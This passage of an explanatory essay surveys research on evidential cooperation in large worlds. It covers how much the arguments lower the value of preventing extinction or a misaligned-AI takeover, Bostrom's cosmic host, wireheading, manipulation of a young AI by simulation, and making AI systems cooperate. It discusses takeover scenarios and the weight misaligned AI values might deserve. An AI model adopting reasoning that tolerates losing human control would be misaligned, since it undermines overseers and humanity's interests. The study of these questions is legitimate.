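The factor 1 − *p* appears because this work matters only in civilizations whose AI is misaligned, and Soto assumes that alignment is about equally hard everywhere. The factor 1 − *F* removes the few misaligned systems in other civilizations that happen to share our values.

Suppose *c* is 10%, *F* is 9%, *α* is 3% and *α*′ is 1%. Like-minded civilizations then contribute 0.003 to the bracket, and all the others contribute about 0.008. Nearly three quarters of the additional effect therefore comes from civilizations that don't share our values, even though we influence each of them only a third as much.

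Soto also counts what correlated civilizations stop doing. If our choice makes them more likely to work on cooperation, they have less effort left for alignment. He approximates this by assuming that every unit of evidence for one of the three kinds of work is half a unit of evidence against each of the other two, which prevents ECL from inflating the value of all three at once. If all three were equally valuable and our influence on each were the same, the gains and losses would cancel out, and ECL would make no difference.

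Soto found that small positive correlations affected the results less than he had expected but were still decisive in many cases. He doesn't say which kind of work they favored. The model gives some reason to expect that they favored cooperation work, at least if we influence civilizations with other values. More alignment work by those civilizations mostly creates systems with their own values, which does little for ours, but our values can gain from better bargaining if they make their systems more cooperative.

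Soto doubts whether ECL should be included at all, because our choice of what to work on may depend so much on our particular history that it is hardly evidence about anyone else's. He says a wager on stronger correlations might answer this objection. He also tried more complex models that include trade, escalation and running out of resources. Strong opinions about some inputs could change the results of these models drastically, but cooperation work was competitive with alignment once he allowed for a reasonable amount of uncertainty. He published only a short summary of this analysis, so others can't easily check which assumptions the result depends on.

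If DiGiovanni is right that our decisions correlate mainly with those of agents who share our values, *α*′ is close to zero and most of the additional effect in the example disappears. But Soto's basic model doesn't include ECL, so people who reject ECL can still use the model to compare cooperation work with alignment.

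## Does it matter less whether humans, aliens or AI systems control the future?

If humanity dies out or loses control to misaligned AI, someone else may use the part of space that we could have settled. A person who cares only about her own values could regard either outcome as a nearly total loss. ECL gives her some reason to value what whoever replaces us wants, which makes both outcomes less bad. Finnveden considers both effects minor and thinks ECL is unlikely to reduce the value of preventing either outcome by more than half.

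### How much is lost if humans die out?

Finnveden treats extinction from causes other than AI separately, because if nobody from Earth settles space, aliens will probably settle some of what we would have. If whoever reaches a region first can keep it, he estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of the space that humans would get, and would reach the other two thirds later than we would have.

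Another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth after us. He finds this fairly likely because he has the impression that intelligence has recently increased fast compared with the time Earth has left. If there is only a one-third chance that it doesn't happen, the expected share of our space that nobody ever uses is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9.

Let *w* be the weight that alien values deserve compared with your own, and treat a new species on Earth as alien too. Others would use 8/9 of the space, so extinction destroys

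1 − (8/9)*w*

of the value of a human future. In the table, the last column is for a catastrophe so severe that intelligence never returns to Earth, which would leave a third of the space empty.

| Weight on alien values (*w*) | Loss if intelligence may re-evolve | Loss if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 18% | 84% | 88% |
| 45% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 100% | 11% | 33% |

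In the most extreme case, ECL takes you from not caring about alien values at all to caring about them as much as your own. Preventing extinction then becomes about a tenth as valuable, which is Finnveden's upper limit on the reduction. But he would be surprised if random alien values deserved more than half as much weight as ours. At half weight, extinction would destroy at least half of the value even if aliens were certain to take all the space we would have used.

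ECL changes less for someone who already cared about aliens. On Finnveden's rough figures, the weight rises from 18% to 45%, so the loss from extinction falls from 84% to 60%. Preventing extinction therefore keeps more than 70% of its earlier value for that person. The weight would have to reach about 65% for ECL to halve the earlier value.

Even these figures probably overstate how much people should change their priorities, because they rest on the assumption that twice as much influence over the universe is twice as good. Finnveden notes that people with other plausible values would have less reason to change their priorities. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, for example, gains nothing if an alien civilization takes its place.

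As elsewhere in ECL, the reason to accept a worse outcome here is what others do in return. If we shift a little effort from preventing extinction to making sure that any settlement of space goes well, that is evidence that distant aliens do the same. Some of them may die out as a result, leaving their space to neighbors who, in some cases, share our values.

The aliens who died out may still have made a good decision. In Finnveden's example, a species moves resources from preventing other causes of extinction to preventing AI takeover. This lowers its risk of AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points and raises its risk of extinction from other causes by 0.1001 points. Its total risk rises by 0.0001 points, but it becomes 0.1 points more likely to leave its neighbors empty space instead of space that an AI controls, which is a thousand times the added risk. The species should accept that risk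 if it values leaving the space empty, including the evidence this gives about what others do, more than a thousandth as much as its own survival.

Some of those neighbors may have lost control to misaligned AI. Finnveden doesn't expect such civilizations to significantly outnumber those with evolved values, but they could be about as numerous. Suppose half the space we left went to misaligned AI systems whose values deserve 10% weight, and the other half to civilizations whose values deserve 45%. The average weight would be 27.5%, and extinction would destroy about 76% of the value instead of 60%.

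### Would another civilization do as well as ours?

The calculation has so far treated a human future as fully valuable, though humans might do many things with a galaxy that you wouldn't want. Let *h* be the value of a human future, where 1 means that it serves your values perfectly. The values of other humans count toward *h* with whatever weight you give them. The share of this value that extinction destroys is then

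1 − (8/9)(*w*/*h*).

If *w* is 45%, the loss is 56% when *h* is 0.9, but only 33% when *h* is 0.6. So the loss depends on how much you trust future humans as well as how much you care about aliens.

The civilization-similarity hypothesis holds that *w* and *h* are about equal, meaning that the same resources would do about as much good, in expectation, if another space-faring civilization controlled them instead of ours. Extinction would then destroy only about a ninth of the value. A person could accept this without accepting ECL.

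One argument for the hypothesis is that we can observe humanity only as it is now and can barely predict what its distant descendants will do. If we can't tell whether they will do better or worse than other civilizations, we should expect them to be about average until we find strong evidence that humans are unusual.

Aliens who settle space may also vary less than aliens in general, because the same kinds of competition and the same need to cooperate shaped them all. But we can infer little from these pressures about what the settlers ultimately want to do with a galaxy.

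The argument from ignorance is also stronger for a neutral observer than for a human. Your values developed among humans, so future humans are more likely to share them than aliens, who would have to arrive at them independently. Finnveden's guess of only 10% overlap with other civilizations, if his values turn out to be complex, reflects this. The hypothesis is easier to believe if your values are simple, or if you expect human values to change so much that your descendants will be as strange to you as aliens.

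If the hypothesis is true, it reduces the value of preventing extinction much more than the value of alignment. Extinction leaves our space to other civilizations, while a misaligned AI might settle that space itself and keep them out.

### When would a misaligned AI's values count?

An AI takeover would at least satisfy the AI's values. Finnveden thinks this could be slightly good under ECL, provided that many distant AI systems sympathetic to ECL share those values.

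This gives no weight to an AI with purely local goals or goals that no cooperator shares. Finnveden warns that AI systems might not have universe-wide values by default and might not be sympathetic to ECL.

Whether distant AI systems would share our AI's goals depends on how they get their goals. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, a short supplement to his 2017 paper, Oesterheld writes that both what the creators value and what they are technically able to build influence a system's goals. Evolved values are complicated, so he thinks most systems may end up with a simple approximation of their creators' values, or with instructions for learning them.

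Some failures would leave an AI system with little interest in the rest of the multiverse. In wireheading, for example, a system pursues its reward signal instead of what the signal was supposed to measure. Oesterheld also mentions that distant AI systems could run many simulations of a young AI's surroundings, so that it concludes it is probably inside one of them and that they control its environment. This could change the young AI's goals if they depend on what it learns from its surroundings. He suggests that systems with goals that can be changed like this may therefore be less common, and that systems willing to manipulate others this way may control more resources than we would otherwise expect. But he thought AI safety was too young a field for anyone to know how AI values will differ from evolved ones.

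If alignment tends to fail in the same way everywhere, misaligned systems may have a lot in common. In a draft manuscript, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that almost all alignment failures, across all civilizations, lead to the same goal. He claims only that we don't understand the mechanisms well enough to rule this out.

Suppose that half of all civilizations lose control to AI systems that want as many computers as possible to exist anywhere in the universe. If ours does too, a large share of the agents in the universe will welcome the result. If the takeovers instead produce systems with a thousand different goals, each goal has only a thousandth as many supporters among those systems. Under ECL, a takeover by systems with the shared goal would be much easier to accept, as long as the systems reason about correlated choices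 and our choices are evidence about theirs.

But systems can have the same kind of goal without wanting the same outcome. Bostrom gives the example of superintelligent systems that each want high reward for themselves. Creating another such system does nothing for the existing ones, which would prefer a system that wanted *them* to get high reward. Wireheading could therefore be very common among misaligned AI systems and still give us no reason to tolerate a takeover by one of them.

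Some goals might also make systems less likely to cooperate. A commenter on the forum post *Acausal normalcy* points out that, under ECL, agents who try to exploit others exclude themselves from the group of cooperators. If systems with a certain goal usually try to exploit others, that goal gets little weight, even if it is very common.

### Are our choices evidence about what AI systems do?

Finnveden notes that the minds and decisions of misaligned AI systems probably differ from ours more than those of aliens do, so our choices are probably weaker evidence about what these systems choose. For example, a person on Earth might be deciding whether to give up part of her career for someone else's values, while a distant AI that has already taken over its planet decides how to use a million stars.

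Otherwise, he thinks much the same considerations apply here as between humans with different values, though an AI would usually resemble us less than another human does.

Oesterheld expects AI systems to take such reasoning seriously. Researchers haven't settled on a formal decision theory to build into them, but he finds it plausible that they will be able to reason well about correlated choices. This ability may matter more for them than for other agents, because their source code can be read and copied. For instance, an AI with a thousand copies often has to make the same choice as all of them.

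That is a good reason to expect AI systems to cooperate with their copies, but a weaker reason to expect their choices to correlate with ours. An AI might understand correlated decisions perfectly and conclude that humans reason too differently for their choices to correlate with its own. ECL requires both that the AI accepts this kind of reasoning and that our choices are evidence about how it acts on that reasoning.

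An AI's decisions might correlate more with ours if its task resembled ours. For example, a misaligned AI that wants to build a more capable successor has to decide how much effort to put into making the successor share its goals and how much into making it cooperative toward others. Humans who build AI face a similar choice. But this would be only one of many decisions the AI makes.

Oesterheld also considers the possibility that superintelligent systems could predict in detail how beings like us behave. They would then have no reason of this kind to cooperate, just like the player in the donation game who learns how the others have replied.

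Oesterheld replies that an AI should commit itself to cooperating before it can estimate how many humans in the multiverse cooperate. He expects AI systems to learn about superrationality before they know enough evolutionary psychology to make that estimate. At that point, a system would still benefit from committing itself, because its commitment would be evidence that others make similar ones.

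If this is right, the relevant correlation is between our choices and those of a young AI that is still uncertain about everyone else. Its position would be somewhat more like ours than a mature superintelligence's would be. But the AI has to understand the argument and be able to bind itself while it is still ignorant of what we do. It could miss this opportunity if it learned about human behavior first, perhaps because its developers trained it to predict what people do.

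Oesterheld concludes that we should try to cooperate with AI systems. Finnveden is less sure. For now, he is more inclined to cooperate with evolved civilizations that haven't yet built advanced AI, though after more thought he might find cooperation with misaligned AI systems just as reasonable. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Oesterheld also thinks the correlation may be much weaker, in which case he would give AI systems less weight than evolved minds.

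If DiGiovanni is right about correlation, our choices are hardly any evidence of what an AI with completely different goals would choose, so an AI takeover would be almost as bad as it seemed before considering ECL.

### Does this change which risk comes first?

Even if our choices correlate with those of AI systems, Finnveden would be surprised if random AI values deserved more than half as much weight as ours. Preventing an AI takeover would therefore keep at least half its value, and probably more, because the AI might not have suitable values.

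Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has universe-wide values that distant cooperators share, and that these values would deserve 30% weight. Otherwise, what it wants is worth nothing to you. An AI takeover would then preserve, on average, 15% of the value of a human future. In the most favorable case, where the AI is certain to have such values and they deserve 50% weight, it would preserve half.

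This lowers the priority of preventing AI takeovers, but ECL also lowers the priority of preventing other causes of extinction, which Finnveden considers the most obvious alternative for people who want to protect the long-term future. The two effects therefore partly cancel out when such people choose between the two kinds of work.

For example, suppose a million dollars can reduce extinction risk by 1.5 times as much as it can reduce takeover risk. The table combines this ratio with the losses from the earlier examples. Without ECL, extinction destroys 84% of the value of a human future and a takeover destroys all of it. With ECL, extinction destroys 60% and a takeover destroys 85%. A third project, which relieves suffering today, is worth 88 units with or without ECL.

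| Value of a million dollars spent on | Before ECL | With ECL |
|---|---|---|
| preventing extinction | 126 | 90 |
| preventing AI takeover | 100 | 85 |
| relieving suffering today | 88 | 88 |

Preventing extinction and preventing a takeover both become less valuable, but preventing extinction still ranks first. The third project moves from last place to second. So ECL could make someone more interested in other work even if it doesn't change how she ranks the two risks.

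The two effects don't cancel out exactly. In the example, preventing extinction loses almost 30% of its value and preventing a takeover loses 15%, so alignment work gains slightly relative to extinction prevention. If the extinction project had been only 1.3 times as effective per dollar, it would have led by about 109 to 100 before accounting for ECL and trailed by 78 to 85 afterward. People who considered the two about equally important might therefore come to favor alignment work.

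A takeover would also leave less for others than extinction would. With these figures, extinction preserves 40% of the value of a human future, because aliens would use most of the space. A takeover preserves only 15%, because the AI takes space from aliens whose values deserve more weight than its own. A takeover would be less bad than extinction only if the AI's values deserved more than 40% weight on average. An AI that destroyed humanity but never left Earth would be an exception, since aliens could still settle most of the space.

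Many people who fear an AI takeover worry mainly about the humans alive at the time, and ECL could make a large difference to those humans. Finnveden suggests that an AI sympathetic to ECL might leave humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. It would have a reason to do this only if some distant agents specifically want civilizations like ours to survive, and want this more than the other things the AI could do with those resources. A solar system is a tiny fraction of the space at stake, so this possibility hardly changes the 85%.

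### Would distant agents want humans to be in control?

Finnveden's calculations use your own values to compare other futures with a human one. Distant cooperators would use theirs, and they may not value a human future highly. If humans took factory farming with them when they settled space, or created digital minds and ignored their suffering, they could resemble Oesterheld's happy, art-loving aliens who mistreat less intelligent beings. An agent who cared about the victims might prefer that nobody settled our part of space.

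She wouldn't necessarily prefer a misaligned AI, though, because it might create suffering on the same scale, for instance by running simulations of conscious beings for its own purposes. If ECL gives us a reason to worry about what distant agents would think of a human future, it may be a better reason to improve that future than to hand it over.

Bostrom describes what others would want from us in terms of a cosmic host, his term for the entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilizations and superintelligent AI systems, and could also include a god or the creators of a simulation, if we live in one. He believes such a host probably exists and that we may have moral and self-interested reasons to respect its norms. His argument is therefore broader than ECL, which relies only on agents whose decisions correlate with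 ours.

He suggests that the host would plausibly care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what goals it has. How cooperative the AI is depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily limited resources satisfy it. He points out that most humans would much rather be certain of getting one galaxy than have a 1% chance of getting a hundred, because they want the first galaxy much more than the next ninety-nine.

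Suppose humans control a hundred galaxies and get 90% of what they want from the first ten. They could devote the other ninety to other agents' values and lose only a tenth of what they want. An AI that wants to fill every galaxy with its favorite object would lose 90% by doing the same, so it would need a much larger return before it agreed to share.

From this, Bostrom draws different conclusions for different kinds of alignment failure:

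- If misaligned systems usually want unlimited resources, the host might prefer that we solve alignment.
- If they all share a single goal, and the host consists mostly of such systems, it may prefer that we fail, even though the new AI would want unlimited resources.
- If they have several competing goals of this kind, the host may again prefer that we solve alignment.

Bostrom's claim that limited resources satisfy humans fairly easily is questionable. People who turn down the gamble may be thinking about their own lives, which a second galaxy would hardly improve. Once they had everything they wanted for themselves, some might still want to fill every remaining galaxy with art or happy people. Forethought expects this of very rich people. If so, future humans may be less willing to share than Bostrom assumes.

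He also notes that making an AI easy to satisfy could be technically easier than making it share all our values. So a system could be misaligned by human standards and still be a good neighbor. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), which examines Bostrom's argument, points out that he uses "alignment" differently from most AI safety work, because he doesn't limit an aligned AI to preserving parochial values.

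Bostrom thinks the host may also want us to build superintelligence, as long as the result is good enough from its point of view, because it may have no direct access to our region and a cooperative superintelligence would give it influence here. He thinks the host could accept a delay to solve the alignment problem, provided that the delay didn't significantly raise the risk that we never build superintelligence. The host has less reason to want our superintelligence if Finnveden's estimate is right and other civilizations would eventually settle most of our space, since it could then gain influence there without our help.

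### Does it matter what an AI wants if it compromises?

Oesterheld argues that the values our AI starts with matter even if it cooperates. They may seem not to, because if all advanced AI systems accept ECL and act on the same compromise utility function, an AI that started with human values would behave much like one that started with any other values.

Suppose a million AI systems have equal resources, and each divides its resources among everyone's values in proportion to how many systems hold them. If one more of them starts out with your values, each of the million gives those values an additional millionth of its resources. The total gain equals one system's entire resources, which is what your values would have gained if that system had served them alone. The compromise spreads the benefit across the universe without reducing it, and could increase it because systems can serve your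 values wherever that is easiest.

In practice, distant AI systems can't observe the values of an AI built on Earth. They have to estimate how common different values are, and a single AI won't change their estimates. But our decision to work on alignment is evidence that correlated civilizations do so too. If an additional 1% of all AI systems start out with their creators' values as a result, well-informed systems everywhere should give evolved values more weight. Your own values benefit to the extent that other civilizations hold the same or similar values.

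Bostrom considers a related argument for indifference. Suppose the host consists of superintelligent systems that civilizations like ours created, and that many of them already have any goal we might give to our AI. Whichever goal we choose, we add one more system from the same distribution, which might seem fair to those already there. He thinks this conclusion would be very shaky. The host might include other kinds of beings, or its norms might give more weight to powerful members than to numerous ones. And if the existing systems each want something for themselves, they don't benefit from a new one that wants the same kind of thing for itself.

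Initial values matter even more if a compromise isn't certain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that our AI will act on a compromise that gives your values 5% of its resources, whatever it wanted at first. Otherwise, it spends everything on its own goals. If it starts out with your values, they get 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 100% = 71.5% of its resources on average. If it starts out with unrelated values, yours get only 1.5%. If DiGiovanni's doubts about ECL hold even for advanced superintelligences, ECL gives an AI no reason to depart from its initial values. Your values would then get almost nothing from an AI that didn't already share them, unless it had some other reason to compromise.

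## What should be done now, and what left to better-informed successors?

Most of the recommendations so far concern what people today should do with their own time, money and influence. Several proponents think ECL matters more for what later decision-makers do. Finnveden argues that those decision-makers will know much more about which values exist elsewhere and will decide directly what to do with the universe. Oesterheld also wants to ensure that our descendants cooperate with distant agents, because our descendants will be smarter and better at finding ways to help.

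Our successors could have far more resources than we do. Suppose a future civilization will control a billion galaxies and would devote a tenth of them to other cooperators' values if it accepted ECL. Someone who raises the probability of acceptance by one in a million adds, on average, the equivalent of 100 galaxies to those values. Nobody alive today could give distant agents anything comparable directly. However, it is hard to find an action that changes the probability at all.

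Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred's *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* treats trying to make our successors cooperate as cooperation in its own right. If we try sincerely, that is evidence that civilizations like ours try too. If a thousand of them try and only 200 succeed, those 200 can still promote the values of the 800 that failed. A half-hearted attempt would be evidence of half-hearted attempts elsewhere.

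### Should people study ECL and tell others about it?

Oesterheld wants more research on how to construct the compromise, what distant cooperators value, and which actions would help them most. In a rough guess at the value of such research, Christiano once supposed that working out what ECL recommends and building a suitable AI might be 20% as good as building an aligned AI, and 20% as tractable. Multiplying the two gives 4%. He also thought ECL could add value in other ways, and guessed that having all the relevant answers about ECL would be 5–10% as valuable as having all the relevant answers about alignment. He later said that both 20% figures seemed too low.

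Oesterheld also finds it plausible that small groups of cooperators should spread the idea before they try to help distant agents directly. If one of them convinces two other people, she doubles her impact compared with cooperating on her own, because two people now do the work she would have done. Those two can convince others in turn. He expects this to stop when nobody is left who is willing to think about such speculative topics.

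The arithmetic assumes that the converts have as much to contribute as she does and wouldn't have accepted ECL without her. They also have to do some cooperative work eventually, because distant agents gain nothing as long as every convert only recruits more converts.

Persuasion can also backfire if agents correlate mainly with those who share their values. Suppose you persuade a like-minded friend to cooperate, and she moves 20 of the 100 hours she spent on your shared values to other people's values. Your values lose 20 hours of her work, and like-minded persuaders elsewhere cause similar losses. You can make up for this only if persuaders with other values also win converts, who then help your values. If DiGiovanni is right, your choice is hardly any evidence that they do.

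### How could people make AI systems cooperate?

Designers could build the compromise into an AI's goals. Oesterheld suggests giving the AI a description of whose values to look for, rather than a list of everyone's values. The AI would identify cooperators in its model of the multiverse, work out their goals and combine them. He thinks this may be about as hard to specify as having an AI do the same for humans. But if ECL turns out to be wrong, an AI built this way would keep pursuing aliens' values for no reason, which would be much worse than giving it our own values.

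He sees several advantages in letting the AI discover the compromise for itself. It could correct our mistakes about what the compromise should contain, and it could stop spending resources on other agents if it found that there weren't any. To discover the compromise, the AI mainly has to reason in accordance with the right decision theory. Designers might never write that theory down, since an AI's way of deciding may result from other design choices. Researchers would therefore have to find out which design choices lead to which ways of deciding.

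Oesterheld could "very well imagine" that this work is among the most effective that effective altruists have considered, because few people do it and the gains might be large. In an online discussion of his paper, he said that neither moral pluralism nor moral reflection was a strong candidate for a top priority. He thought it was much more important to make sure that AI uses the right decision theory, and that this would matter even without ECL but was drastically more valuable because of it.

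One of Oesterheld's examples suggests that a very capable AI with a bad decision theory might fix only part of the problem by itself. Suppose a perfect predictor tells you that it will make copies of you tonight and that you will play the donation game against them tomorrow. It also leaves you a book on how to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis. Even if you care only about what your actions cause, you should use the book today to make yourself cooperate, because your copies will inherit the commitment and tomorrow it will be too late to influence them.

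An AI that follows causal decision theory could therefore change itself to cooperate with any copies that someone makes of it later. But it would have no reason to make itself cooperate with distant agents, because they aren't copies of its future self. (Oesterheld makes a partial exception for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a commitment made now carries over into branches that split off later.) The AI could improve itself by its own standards and still reject ECL. To accept ECL, it would have to conclude that its original decision theory was mistaken, and nobody knows how likely that is.

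### Which mistakes couldn't successors correct?

Finnveden is more cautious about what to do now. He thinks that if we take ECL seriously, it is very important that humanity eventually understands these topics and decides wisely, but he would leave most questions about what it should eventually do to the future. People can help by making it more likely that humanity builds a healthy and philosophically competent civilization, which he notes was already important without ECL. He is mainly interested in whether anything is urgent, and gives two examples of mistakes that might be irreversible.

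In the first, people rush to commit to tough demands because they believe they are in a commitment race. This gamble could leave everyone worse off, so Finnveden finds it plausible that ECL would discourage it. If so, that would be a reason to spread knowledge of ECL.

In the second, people learn too much too early. Finnveden says that we have no formalized decision theory whose followers can't be harmed by information. Someone who follows evidential decision theory can lose influence by learning things, like the player in the donation game who hears the postal worker's prediction.

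For example, suppose an AI can give up 1 unit by its own values to provide 5 units to a distant AI, which has the same choice. The first AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the distant AI helps if the first one does, and a 30% chance if the first one doesn't. Helping is then worth 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5 units and not helping is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the first AI should help.

Now suppose it first runs a simulation that reveals what the other AI does.

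| | The other AI helps | The other AI doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| It helps | 4 | −1 |
| It doesn't help | 5 | 0 |

Whichever column the AI finds itself in, it gets 1 unit more by not helping, and its choice is no longer evidence about anything it doesn't already know. If looking first and then refusing is as much evidence about the other AI as simply refusing was, it can expect only 1.5 units, which is 1 unit less than if it hadn't looked. Ordinarily, free information can't make a decision worse on average, because you can always act as you would have without it. This AI could do that too, but its decision theory rules that out once it knows the answer.

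Successors therefore need to learn what distant agents value without learning too much about what those agents do. Even this may not be enough, because other facts can also undo a compromise. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each receive the controls of a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can either send some cake to herself or send 20% more to the other. They can't communicate, but they think alike.

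Suppose the two flavors are equally likely, a portion is worth 2 units to the agent who prefers its flavor and 1 to the other, and each portion sent to the other agent becomes 1.2 portions. Before the agents know the flavor, their best plan is to send all the cake to whoever likes it more. That agent gets 2.2 portions, worth 4.4 units, and the other gets nothing, so each can expect 2.2 units, compared with 1.5 if both kept their own cake.

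Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The plan now gives the strawberry lover nothing, though she could have had 1 unit by keeping her own cake. If they haven't committed to the plan, they may renegotiate for terms that now seem fair, such as sending each other cake. She then gets 1.2 units and the vanilla lover gets 2.4. But if they always renegotiated like this, each could expect only 1.8 units before learning the flavor, compared with 2.2 under the original plan.

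Oesterheld concludes that research into whether a compromise benefits you can, in theory, be harmful if you haven't already committed yourself. He recommends updatelessness, which means following the plan you would have chosen before you learned the new facts. If a piece of information would greatly change how much weight cooperators want to give each other's values, he thinks it would be important to persuade them to become updateless before they learn it. But he doubts this will happen often, because you would need broad and reliable knowledge of the entire multiverse to show that a compromise was bad for you overall.

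This remedy is itself an early commitment, so it partly conflicts with Finnveden's warning against rash ones. A commitment to a tough demand takes from the other side, while the cake plan makes both agents better off in expectation. But people could also commit to a cooperative plan because of a philosophical mistake. An AI that had irrevocably bound itself to help distant agents couldn't stop if it later learned that none existed. It would do better to make a commitment that lapses if the reasoning behind it proves wrong but holds if the result is merely unlucky. It would then have to tell these two cases apart when it had a strong motive to confuse them.

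According to Finnveden, both risks arise when people learn and commit to things in the wrong order, so careful thought could reduce them but careless thought could increase them. He suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

### Can the work wait?

Nguyen and Aldred argue that it can't all wait, because we may be able to influence some futures only now. They describe three:

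- We build a misaligned AI and lose control of it.
- We build an AI that does what its operators intend, but they don't want it to consider ECL.
- We give an AI our values but don't prevent it from making serious errors when it starts to think about such unfamiliar questions.

Nguyen and Aldred's argument is strongest if what we do in the next few years affects the conclusions that future people and AI systems reach about decision theory. If they would reach the same conclusions anyway, they could work everything out without our help. Nguyen and Aldred also acknowledge that making AI systems act on ECL might reduce the chance of aligning them.

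*Acausal safety: fund a team to do research and interventions*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, makes a similar case. It calls the work urgent and rejects leaving it to future humans with AI assistance, because the decision theory that AI systems end up with may depend on how they start out. It claims that even an aligned AI could lose all of humanity's resources if it handled acausal interactions badly, but could multiply the value humanity creates if it handled them well.

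Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory for many years, thinks people are unlikely to understand it well enough in time to specify the version an AI should use for decisions as consequential as whether and how to act on ECL. He points to the number of open questions and the slow pace of research. He would rather make AI systems philosophically competent and let them solve decision theory themselves before they make such decisions.

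Nguyen agreed with much of this and said that one reason for not working on the topic exclusively was a lack of exciting ideas for what to do. Dai's reply is a strong objection to choosing a decision theory for AI systems now, but it doesn't show that all the work can wait. Someone still has to make the systems philosophically competent, and developers might not do that by default. Competence may also not be enough. Unlike a proof, a decision theory has no agreed test, so two equally capable systems that start with different views might never converge.

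Nguyen's own suggestions are modest. Researchers could test how AI systems' views on decision theory change under different conditions, and whether their competence in it grows with their other abilities. They could also study whether some training methods favor a particular decision theory. This would help them learn how much the starting point matters without deciding which theory is right.

Nguyen also suggests that it might be good to make an AI aware of ECL early, because it might otherwise do something that weakens its correlation with other agents. This conflicts with Finnveden's precaution, which would keep the AI from thinking about ECL until later. Nguyen admits that the resulting loss of influence may be negligible, or that correlation may not work this way at all. Until researchers know more, Finnveden's delay seems safer for systems that can make binding commitments or run detailed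 simulations of other agents. The timing matters less for systems that can do neither.

Some agreements might also be possible only before we know how things turn out. For example, civilizations that succeed at alignment could devote some of their resources to the values of those that fail. Nguyen finds it plausible that we should want to take part, but isn't sure whether people would have to commit in advance. As with the cake, a civilization that already knows it has succeeded might no longer see a reason to share.

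Jim's doubts about what people can find out are less of a problem here. But if DiGiovanni is right about correlation, successors who reason well may conclude that they have little reason to cooperate. Improving their reasoning would still help them avoid mistakes, but it would produce much smaller gains from cooperation.

### Who is working on this?

In 2022, ECL was one of three concrete research programs at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR reported in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* that Emery Cooper had worked mainly on what ECL implies for cause prioritization, including how to construct the compromise utility function. Daniel Kokotajlo had modeled ECL and identified the main questions that determine how much it should affect decisions, but he left for OpenAI early that year. Both had many unpublished ideas. CLR was short of money and had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%.

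The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) doesn't say why ECL is no longer one of its research priorities. Its *2025 Plans* come closest to an explanation, though they don't mention ECL. CLR wanted to devote most of its research to experiments with language models that outsiders could easily understand. It hoped to build the expertise and reputation to work with AI companies and the wider AI safety community, because many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on those groups. Research on ECL doesn't fit that plan very well. Kokotajlo's departure and a shortage of money may also have contributed.

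The shift doesn't show that CLR rejected the argument. In 2022, it had pointed out that ECL would make its work on cooperation between AI systems more valuable. CLR has also continued some closely related research on "acausal safety," including guidance for the people who oversee AI systems on how to prevent serious mistakes in acausal trade, in which agents cooperate by predicting each other, without any causal contact (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). For 2026, CLR planned to hire someone whose tasks would include coordinating acausal safety researchers. Its main agendas, however, were the personas that language models adopt and ways of bargaining that make conflict less harmful without leaving any party worse off.

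Some of the people who developed ECL have moved in the same direction. Nguyen (2025), in *Chi Nguyen's Shortform*, described a project with Oesterheld and Cooper to get language models to help with their research on making future AI systems safe in acausal interactions. As a first step, they were training a model to judge critiques of philosophical arguments, and they needed many good and bad arguments about decision theory and other topics to do this. The project is compatible with Dai's advice, since a model that can recognize bad arguments might help people or AI systems reason better about decision theory without anyone choosing a theory in advance.

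Funding for such work has been unstable. The Manifund proposal was to house part of its project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and to start by studying how AI systems respond to requests that bear on decision theory. Nguyen received money through Manifund for a project called *Acausal research and interventions*, and later reported that its funding and organizational situation had changed a lot and still wasn't fully settled. Nguyen posted a final report about five months later.
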